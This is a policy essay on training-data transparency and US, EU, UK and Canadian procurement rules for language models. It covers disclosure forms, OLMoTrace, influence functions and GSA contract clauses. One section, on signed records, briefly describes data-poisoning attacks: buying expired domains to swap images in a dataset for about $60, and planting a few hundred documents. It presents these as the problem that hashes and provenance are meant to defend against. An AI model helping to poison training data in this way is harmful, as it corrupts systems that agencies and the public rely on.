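The threat seems to have partly worked. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press could find no forms from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and all three have since published some. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a form in early August, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had published forms too by December. The quality of the forms has improved less than their number. GPT-6 Astra's form, published a month after enforcement began, got the same grades as GPT-5.2's.

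The forms may not improve until a developer is fined. The procedural rules for imposing fines were still in draft in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work. A buyer should therefore treat the form as the developer's own statement.

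### California and the case for secrecy

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train any generative AI system released since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data are under copyright or contain personal information, and when the developer collected them.

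The law exempts systems developed for defence or national security and available only to a federal entity. ChatGPT Mil may therefore be exempt, although the public version of ChatGPT is not. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. An armed force that wants to know what its own version of a model was trained on has to use its contract to ask for the information.

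The summaries that companies have posted under the California law are not impressive. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, said the layout of Anthropic's summary looked like Claude's work and took this as a sign that the company was not treating the law seriously. The layout does not show that anything in the summary is wrong.

Three days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)), and that the state was taking its property and compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California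 AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The company appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). Campaigners expected the appeals court to rule by the end of 2026.

One of those campaign groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), replies in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a good answer about the raw material, but a weaker one about which pages a developer keeps and how often it repeats them, which a company could spend millions of dollars working out. However, the California law requires a summary, not those details, and Sokhansanj (2026) calls it "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

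Developers also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since naming their sources helps anyone who wants to sue them. The Law Society of Ireland warns that a European disclosure could create legal trouble for a developer elsewhere. Fear of lawsuits explains the vague answers better than trade secrecy does, because learning that OpenAI had crawled a particular newspaper would help a rival little but might help the newspaper a lot. That fear does not necessarily justify the vagueness. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), on a brief supporting the law, argues that a few large companies control what the public can know about these systems, and that people need more information to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

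OpenAI and Anthropic already name Common Crawl, which collects pages from any site that allows its crawler, as a source of training data. This weakens another possible argument against publishing a list of sources, that it would tell attackers where to plant false text.

A government buyer could avoid most of these objections by inspecting the records in confidence, which would keep trade secrets from competitors. Developers would still fear lawsuits, because a court might order the agency to hand over what it had seen.

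*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares these laws to nutrition labels, which also need careful design to be useful. A nutrition label helps a shopper who knows what to avoid, but a training-data description such as "reference materials, scientific and technical content" gives an agency no basis for accepting or rejecting a model.

### Matching an answer to training text

Buyers can inspect training data much more closely when the developer releases it. The Allen Institute's tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows a user which phrases in a model's answer appear word for word in its training text, and links to the pages where they appear.

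Searching trillions of tokens within seconds requires an index. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, it checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. With six trillion positions, this takes about 43 steps.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models, describes how the software matches an answer to pages in the corpus. The software splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest stretch that also occurs in the corpus. It adjusts the ends so that no word is cut in half, then drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the longest and rarest stretches, because a common phrase such as "one of the most" would match millions of pages. Finally,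 it ranks the pages it finds by how closely they resemble the whole answer.

The review's example is an answer about the singer Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and the next is "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". The first match ends with the year and the second begins with the contest, and they may come from different pages. Dion did win in 1988, but if the model had written 1987, the tool could still have found matches on both sides of the mistake. A reader has to open the pages and check that one of them makes the whole claim.

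Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did better than a rival method on pieces of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many files share. A model that paraphrases a regulation would presumably cause the same problem.

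### Influence functions

A matching page may have had nothing to do with the answer. Influence functions are a way to estimate which training examples made the model give it. In principle, one could remove an example, train the model again and see whether the answer changed, but each test would cost as much as the original training. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

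influence(*z*) = ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*z*)

where

- *z* is a training example and *p*(*z*) is the probability the model gives it;
- *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its answer;
- ∇ marks the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest;
- *H* records how strongly the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place.

The influence is positive if the change that makes the example more likely also makes the answer more likely. For the largest Olmo 3 model, *H* would be a table with about 10²¹ entries (32 billion squared), so researchers have to approximate it. The formula is also an approximation, and for large networks its result can differ from that of retraining.

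Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models of up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the answer, not just words. A passage had almost no influence if it gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order from the answer.

The passage that causes an answer can also differ from the one that supports it. *TRAK* (2023) presents a faster method of this kind and tests it on fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that lead a model to state a fact. The researchers trained a small model on a set of abstracts and looked at facts it could state only after that training. Keyword search was better than TRAK at finding the abstracts that expressed each fact. But when the researchers removed the abstracts TRAK had chosen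 and retrained the model, it lost more of the facts than when they removed the abstracts that expressed them. Search therefore suits an auditor who wants evidence for a claim, while an engineer who wants to know why a model makes a certain mistake may do better with an influence method.

OLMoTrace needs the corpus, and influence functions need both the corpus and the weights. An agency that rents ChatGPT or Claude has neither, so only the vendor could run these tools for it. Testing from outside does not work well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several published techniques for telling whether a given text was in a model's training corpus, and in most settings the techniques did barely better than guessing.

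### Fully open models

Many developers call a model open when they have released only its weights. An agency can run such a model on its own computers but still knows little about the data used to train it. For Olmo 3 and Apertus, the developers have also released the code and either the training data or the means to rebuild it.

Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, after training it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team applied opt-outs retroactively, removing a site's pages from older snapshots if its owner had blocked AI crawlers by early 2025. It also changed the training loss to make the model less able to reproduce long passages word for word. This protects copyright holders and people's privacy, but it probably makes exact matching less informative.

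Respecting opt-outs may reduce a model's performance less than one would expect. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without pages whose owners had opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. The models got worse at specialised subjects such as biomedicine when the researchers left out the major publishers.

These models are far behind the leading ones. At its release, the larger Apertus model scored about the same on general language tests as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 14 months earlier and which was not the best model even then. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the largest Olmo 3 model needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and the larger Apertus about 6 × 10²⁴. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and leading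 companies passed that level years ago. Much of the gap is due to money, and probably less of it to openness itself.

A fully open model with retrieval might do well at jobs that don't need the latest level of ability, such as sorting letters or finding the right form. For a difficult policy analysis, an agency would have to choose between a model whose training data it can search and one that makes far fewer mistakes, and it should usually choose the more accurate model.

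### What provenance does for legality

Good records help a buyer judge whether a vendor had the right to use its training text, but they rarely settle the question, because courts still disagree about what the law allows. Without records, it is hard even to start making that judgement. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case went to the EU's highest court. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions, since retrieval leaves more visible evidence than training.

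A clean licence also has no bearing on whether a text is true. The French company Pleias, whose models get the highest grades in AIAL's table, trains on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Books out of copyright are mostly old, and an old medical textbook contains advice that doctors would no longer follow.

### Signed records and tampering

Provenance is more useful for security. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations that train or run AI systems. It recommends recording where data came from in a signed log that people can add to but not alter, and checking files with cryptographic hashes.

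A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different code. If the person who assembled a dataset signs its hash with a private key, anyone can later confirm that the file is the version that person approved.

Publishing a hash for each item in a dataset would stop one cheap attack. Developers of some image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of the domains had expired. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the pictures in a large dataset. If the list had included hashes, the attacker's replacements would not have matched. Harmless changes also fail the check, so a user loses every web page whose owner has corrected a typing error.

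An AI bill of materials applies the same idea to a whole system. It is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and code libraries in a product, with their versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats designed for software, now also cover models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to be corrupt, an agency with these lists can find every affected product in minutes. But the list is only as useful as the vendor's entries, and an entry of just "Common Crawl" would be of little help.

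These measures do not detect text that was already false or malicious when the crawler collected it. The few hundred planted documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack would get valid hashes and signatures. The agencies also advise organisations to ask suppliers to certify that their data are free of known compromise, but such a certificate cannot cover a compromise that nobody has found.

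### What provenance does for accuracy

Even a perfect record of a model's training data would not show whether an answer is right. If a model repeats the myth that 93% of communication is non-verbal, a search of the data will probably find many pages that make the same claim, and a reader who counts matches would mistake it for a well-supported fact.

A confabulation has no source in the training data, so in the answer about Regulation 14-307(b), the tool might match ordinary phrases about keeping visitor logs but would find nothing for the number. The missing match is a useful warning, since a real regulation number should appear in the corpus if the model learned it there. It does not prove that the model made the number up, because a model can also state something correct that no page contains, such as a total it calculated from two figures.

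Access to the training corpus is more useful before an agency buys a model than after the model has given an answer. The agency could count the documents that cover its subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that models do worse on subjects that few documents cover, so the agency could rely on retrieval or keep a person in charge where the count is low. It could also look for superseded editions of its own rules. At present, only fully open models allow these checks. For other models, a buyer can learn roughly when the training data end, and can then at least identify the rules that are too recent to be in the data.

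## What do governments require of the language models they buy?

A vendor may disclose information it refuses to publish if a large customer makes disclosure a condition of sale. The US government buys language models for all kinds of agencies, and since 2025 it has set conditions on their truthfulness as well as on data and security. So far it requires little beyond what the leading vendors already gave everyone.

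### The "truth-seeking" principle

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing, set the general terms in two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires contracts to settle who owns the data and to stop vendors from training commercial products on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Agencies must also avoid depending on one vendor, and should prefer American products. M-25-21, on using AI, adds duties for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

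Neither memorandum made truthfulness a condition of sale. President Trump did that in July 2025 with an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. This memorandum, M-26-04, contains two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
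- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It covers questions such as why some wars began, on which historians disagree. But reliable information about how long an office must keep its visitor logs is neither incomplete nor contradictory. If a model lacks that rule and invents Regulation 14-307(b), it breaks the duty to be truthful, but arguably not the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The principle does not plainly require a model to disclose that it lacks information available elsewhere, although doing so would prevent most confabulations.

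In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training process, the known risks and some test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

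OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents of the first three kinds. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has only one paragraph on training data but would presumably meet the minimum. Vought acknowledges that vendors seldom produce all three types of card. A vendor can meet the minimum without a data card, the type most likely to describe the training data.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks its planned use requires it. These optional items are much closer to what defence officials wanted in 2023. They include details of the training steps that affect how factual the answers are, and of the standing instructions for how the model responds when information is incomplete. The agency can also ask for scores on tests of honesty and accuracy that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones, and for features that make the model cite its sources.

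A government can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A truthful answer would reveal changes made to satisfy China's requirement to uphold "core socialist values", but also those made to comply with European copyright law, which are much less of a worry.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Few agencies would lose much by this, since most useful tests do not need the weights. An agency that builds its own model should document how it conducted the pre-training, but it can accept a summary for a model it buys.

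The memorandum also takes into account that many agencies buy through resellers, who know only what the developer tells them. How much an agency learns may therefore depend on a developer with which it has no contract.

Agencies should make the transparency requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report bad answers. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems and models under a free open-source licence are exempt, although agencies should still check the open-source models before use. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a three-year contract signed today could outlast it.

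### How the Energy Department applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to the department's contracting officers, dated 8 May, with a contract clause attached. Before issuing a solicitation, the office that wants an AI system must assess the system's likely impact and how people will oversee it. A high-impact system also needs approval from the department's chief AI officer, lawyers and cybersecurity staff.

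The letter directs officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds and a description of where the data came from in their solicitations. This goes well beyond OMB's four items. The department sensibly sets no figure, because a tool that sorts letters and one that summarises reactor inspections should not have the same threshold, but an office with no test of its own has no basis for choosing one.

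Under the clause, the vendor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs", such as curated data, suitable benchmarks and safeguards against fabricated content, but not that the model's answers will be accurate. If the model invents a contract number, the vendor has still kept its promise as long as those processes were reasonable. The vendor must make corrections at its own expense only if errors are "repeated or systemic", so the department has to count errors before it can demand corrections. Probably no vendor would accept a stricter warranty, because nobody can supply a general-purpose model that is never wrong.

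The clause also weakens the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The letter's definitions repeat OMB's wording, but in the clause truth-seeking means being oriented toward accurate outputs "with documented limitations". A vendor can document that its model is unreliable on recent events without the model warning a user that a particular answer is doubtful.

The terms on records are stronger. The vendor must provide features for logging and auditing users' queries and the model's replies. It must check every year that the system still complies, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect factuality. It must give notice of changes to training data only as far as the sources are "known and disclosable", which could exempt most of the corpus. If the vendor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or suspend part of the system.

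The clause covers contracts in which AI is a predominant function. It does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories, so much of the Department of Energy's most technical work remains outside the rules. The department considered research too complicated to fit the policy and promised further guidance.

### Three versions of one contract clause

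The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, so its standard terms apply to far more vendors than any one department's. The GSA published a first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026, a second on 17 June and a final version in late September. The clause changed as follows.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
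| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | Required, with no example | Most of the wording removed, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Foreign technology | Banned, including components | Contractor must maximise use of American-controlled models | Some foreign-control terms waived for fully open models |
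| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained the most demanding rule on output provenance in any of these American documents. A system that retrieved documents would have had to attribute its sources in full, with direct links and relevant excerpts. It would also have had to summarise the steps between question and answer, and explain why it sent a question to one model and not another. The draft would also have barred a system from refusing requests because of its maker's "discretionary policies", the issue that divided Anthropic and the Defense Department.

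GSA's June draft dropped the ban on refusals but kept the requirement for an auditable summary of how the model reached its output (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Pullin and colleagues point out that the June draft was stricter only on the principles. It removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to the model provider's ordinary commercial practices. The draft also listed the ways a contractor might introduce ideology, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval and standing instructions (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding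 of Data*).

The main sentence of GSA's final version requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That sentence no longer describes the model as "truthful", as the earlier drafts did, but the government may still test for "truthfulness" and suspend a model at any time. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes outputs substantially more biased or less truthful.

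The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formally amending them. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its largest set of government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking with another round of comments is still to come, so the wording may change again.

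The final clause also gives vendors a small reason to publish their training data. It defines a "fully open" model as one whose design, weights, code and training data are all public. Contractors do not have to pass certain foreign ownership and control terms down to the makers of these models. The exception does not cover models with only public weights. Olmo 3 appears to meet the definition, and Apertus, a Swiss model that would have been banned in March, might also meet it.

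### Industry's objections

Contractors objected most to being held responsible for models they do not make. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It also argued that GSA had no authority to make rules for the whole government. Nvidia, which publishes open models, worried instead that duties would fall on developers who never see government data (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

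A reseller cannot retrain GPT-6 Astra, and a laboratory that posts weights for anyone to download cannot know who is using them. GSA largely accepted both companies' arguments. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors, and the terms pass down only to those that handle government data. This is fairer to vendors, but if a model bought through a reseller gives false answers, there may be no party to the contract who can fix it.

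In *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected to the demands for documentation. It argued that contractors cannot record the exact reasoning behind every output because language models are probabilistic, and that commercial developers generally do not reveal how their models work. This is a good objection to requiring summaries of reasoning, which a model might confabulate anyway, but a poor one to requiring source links, because retrieval software selects the documents before the model writes anything and can keep a list of them.

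The coalition also noticed a conflict with GSA's data protection terms, which allowed vendor staff to view government data only when strictly necessary. Support staff who can't see a conversation will struggle to find out why the model made a mistake in it.

*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), which opposes the limits on foreign components, describes a "hidden lineage" in modern AI. It says developers routinely fine-tune open models, distil them into smaller ones and relabel the results, and the final product's documentation often does not mention the original. BSA, the software industry's trade association, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, concluded that contractors often cannot trace where a model came from. If so, a vendor could honestly fill in every form on training data and still leave out a model that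 influenced its own.

BSA also wanted GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. Under the June draft, the government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, and had to reveal them only if it cited bias as the reason for an adverse action. Vendors reasonably want to know the standard they have to meet. But if developers train on published questions, as they may do deliberately or not, scores on those questions mean little. GSA could publish its scoring rules with some sample questions and keep the rest secret, as Artificial Analysis does.

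Smaller firms were more concerned with the practical burden of compliance. PSC (2026), which represents companies that sell services to the government, warned about this burden and asked for the clause to take effect in phases. A company with twenty staff cannot easily keep up with a clause that went through three versions in seven months.

### Can anyone test for truth-seeking and neutrality?

In the executive order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public but, as a customer, is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. His best-known example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, because of how its developers had trained it. An agency that asked for a picture of the founders would have received a false one, so in this case the developers'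 political aim did reduce accuracy.

A government also has to serve people of every party. A benefits office would not let a clerk lecture claimants about politics, and has the same reason to object when a chatbot does. The tests of Chinese models show that a developer or a government can build a slant into a model's answers, and a neutrality rule gives an American agency grounds to reject a model with such a slant.

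Critics reply that the principles are too vague to enforce. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording with "Hallelujah". She called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Neither OMB nor GSA has named a benchmark or a pass mark for truth-seeking. Both GSA drafts required contractors to check outputs against "verified factual sources", but neither draft identified any.

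Gemini 3 Pro scored very differently on two sets of factual questions, so an agency's decision about a model can depend on which test it uses. Under the memorandum, one agency could justify calling Gemini 3 Pro truth-seeking because it answers many questions correctly, and another could justify rejecting it because it guesses.

An agency can solve this problem, at least for a single task, by writing test questions from its own files. It can include some questions that the files do not answer and set the kind of penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose. The contract can then require a minimum score, as the Energy Department's letter allows. Such a test covers both truthfulness and the admission of ignorance. It cannot certify that a model is truth-seeking in general, but agencies do not need it to do so.

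Neutrality is harder to test. OMB suggests prompt pairs, in which a tester asks the same question about, say, a Republican and a Democratic senator and compares the replies. This works for tone and refusals but works badly when the facts about the senators differ. If only one has a criminal conviction, for example, fair descriptions of the two will differ as well.

The two principles can also conflict. The Department of Energy requires that a model's default responses not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A model that correctly calls a popular claim about vaccines false disadvantages a viewpoint. The memorandum does not rank the principles, although Vought accepts that truth-seeking will probably matter more for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

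Officials then have to decide what counts as ideological. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she told Will she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared it could become a way to exclude vendors whose models gave answers officials disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the milder final wording still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than the earlier drafts did.

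There is no public case of an agency rejecting a model under these principles because of its politics, so the critics are describing a risk. The risk is serious because a company with billions of dollars in government sales may adjust its model in advance to avoid a dispute. Most developers sell much the same model to everyone, so the public would get the adjusted answers too.

The order limits this risk somewhat, because it covers judgments that a developer builds in intentionally and allows those that users can readily see. A vendor could therefore comply by publishing its standing instructions to the model, which would give buyers useful information without requiring officials to decide which opinions are neutral. GSA was right to drop most of the neutrality language and keep the duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

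### Rules for defence and intelligence

OMB memorandum M-26-04 applies to military departments and exempts only national security systems, as defined in federal law. These include systems that hold classified information, support intelligence work or help command forces. The definition leaves out unclassified systems for "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll and logistics. The Defense Department bought ChatGPT Mil for unclassified paperwork, so the memorandum probably covers it. The same model on a secret network would be exempt, although OMB encourages departments to apply the memorandum's principles there where practicable.

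For exempt systems, Vought refers to the department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of 2022 and to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The strategy puts into practice the department's 2020 ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Energy Department's letter still listed both the strategy and the directive in May 2026.

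Two of these principles bear directly on the objections of 2023. To be traceable, a system must have "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Department policy therefore already called for the information Holliday wanted when he demanded to know what a model was trained on. To be reliable, a system must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life, which is close to Martell's "acceptability conditions". But the principles guide the department's own conduct and do not oblige a vendor to hand over anything. In December 2024 the department's AI office published a toolkit for applying them to generative AI, which helps project teams ask the right questions but does not entitle them to answers.

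In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main procurement criterion, and to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days. The contract language led to the dispute with Anthropic. The objectivity benchmarks resemble OMB's principles, and it is just as difficult to decide what objectivity means. Neither order requires a vendor to describe its training corpus.

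The intelligence agencies had precise rules on uncertainty and sources long before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires calibration in words by giving analysts a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. The small model that He and colleagues trained with a 90% confidence target was right about 81% of the time, which is near the bottom of the "very likely" range.

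The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence, and bars analysts from stating both in one sentence. If an analyst thinks a coup is likely but has only the word of one doubtful informant, the reader needs to know both. A number computed from a model's token probabilities shows how likely the model is to produce certain words, not how likely the event is or how good the evidence is. It can be high because a rumour appeared on thousands of websites.

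Directive 206 requires finished intelligence reports to cite sources in enough detail for a reader to find each one. Analysts also describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the facts or its reasons to mislead, and summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. Retrieval software can supply the citations, but it can't assess an informant's motives unless somebody has written them down.

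These directives apply to analysts and their reports, and a vendor can sell a model that meets neither directive. An analyst who gets an unsourced claim from a chatbot has to find independent support for it or leave it out. This is a better safeguard than a vendor's promise, but only if the analyst looks for a source rather than attaching a plausible one afterwards, as apparently happened with the "Make America Healthy Again" report.

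### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's five ethical principles to every kind of AI, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for following it. One principle requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs, and designers to build in ways for them to do so. Another requires systems to be demonstrably reliable. The directive resembles the American approach of 2020 but gives more detail about who is responsible. It leaves project teams to obtain the evidence from suppliers.

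The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is guidance for civil servants. Its first principle is that staff should know what AI is and what its limitations are, and it calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, but it sets no accuracy standard. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has more force, because central government departments must publish a record of tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The record includes a description of the model, its data and its performance, though a department that builds on a commercial model can describe only the data it knows about. The duty does not extend to local police forces, so it would not have revealed that West Midlands Police were using Copilot.

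The European Union regulates AI by type of use. Its AI Act classes some public-sector uses as high-risk, such as deciding who receives benefits, assessing asylum claims and weighing evidence in criminal cases. A provider of a high-risk system must document the origin of the training data, declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and design it to keep logs. Regulators can demand access to the documents and the training data, which gives them the strongest inspection powers in any of the rules compared here. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. They also do not cover most office work, such as drafting a national AI policy with a chatbot, as South African officials apparently did.

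The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, and leaves their regulation to member states. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so an army that lent its system to the civil police would bring it under the act. For other public buyers, the Commission has published voluntary model contract clauses that include terms on data, documentation and audits. A small town would probably struggle to get a supplier as large as OpenAI to accept them.

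Canada gives its government the clearest right to inspect a purchased system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when software makes or helps to make an administrative decision about a person or business. Departments must assess the system's impact, test it for bias before launch, check that its data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and give people a meaningful explanation of decisions. If they use proprietary software, they must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case. The directive does not cover national security systems or a model that only drafts briefings. Where it applies, it addresses how to examine a disputed decision after the vendor has moved on to a newer model, a problem the American rules mostly leave to each contract.

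The table compares the rules by what a buyer or an auditor can get from them.

| Jurisdiction | Training data | Accuracy evidence | Uncertainty | Source citation | Audit access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Usually a summary in the vendor's card | Test scores if the agency asks for them | Model must acknowledge gaps and conflicts in the evidence | Optional feature | Government can run its own tests under GSA's clause |
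| US Energy Department | Described where "reasonably knowable" | Minimum scores in solicitations and a yearly check | Vendor documents the model's limitations | No specific rule | Logs and evaluation records |
| US defence, exempt systems | Auditable sources, as a principle | Testing for each defined use | No specific rule | No specific rule | Auditable methods, as a principle |
| US intelligence reports | No rule | Internal review of reports | Fixed terms for likelihood | Required | Readers can trace the sources |
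| UK civil service | Described in a public record for some tools | Described in the same record | Guidance to staff | No specific rule | No general right |
| UK defence | Part of assurance over the system's life | System must be demonstrably reliable | Staff must understand outputs | No specific rule | Depends on the contract |
| EU, high-risk civil uses | Origin documented | Accuracy declared in the instructions | Known limits in the instructions | No specific rule | Regulators can inspect data and documents |
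| EU, military uses | National rules | National rules | National rules | National rules | National rules |
| Canada, administrative decisions | Checks on relevance and accuracy | Testing before launch | No specific rule | Explanation of the decision | Right to access and test proprietary software |

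## How can an agency test and audit a model for a particular task?

The Energy Department tells its offices to set minimum accuracy scores for the AI they buy, but an office can't choose a sensible score until it has a test. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB had already instructed agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must also let the agency keep testing afterwards, perhaps every three or six months. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the real work as closely as possible and be inaccessible to the vendor.

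These duties do not apply to national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memorandum also does not explain how to build a good test.

### Designing the test

A defence travel office that wants a model to answer staff questions about allowances must first define the task precisely enough to test. It has to decide which regulations the model should use, whether the model may calculate a payment, and what the model should do when two rules conflict.

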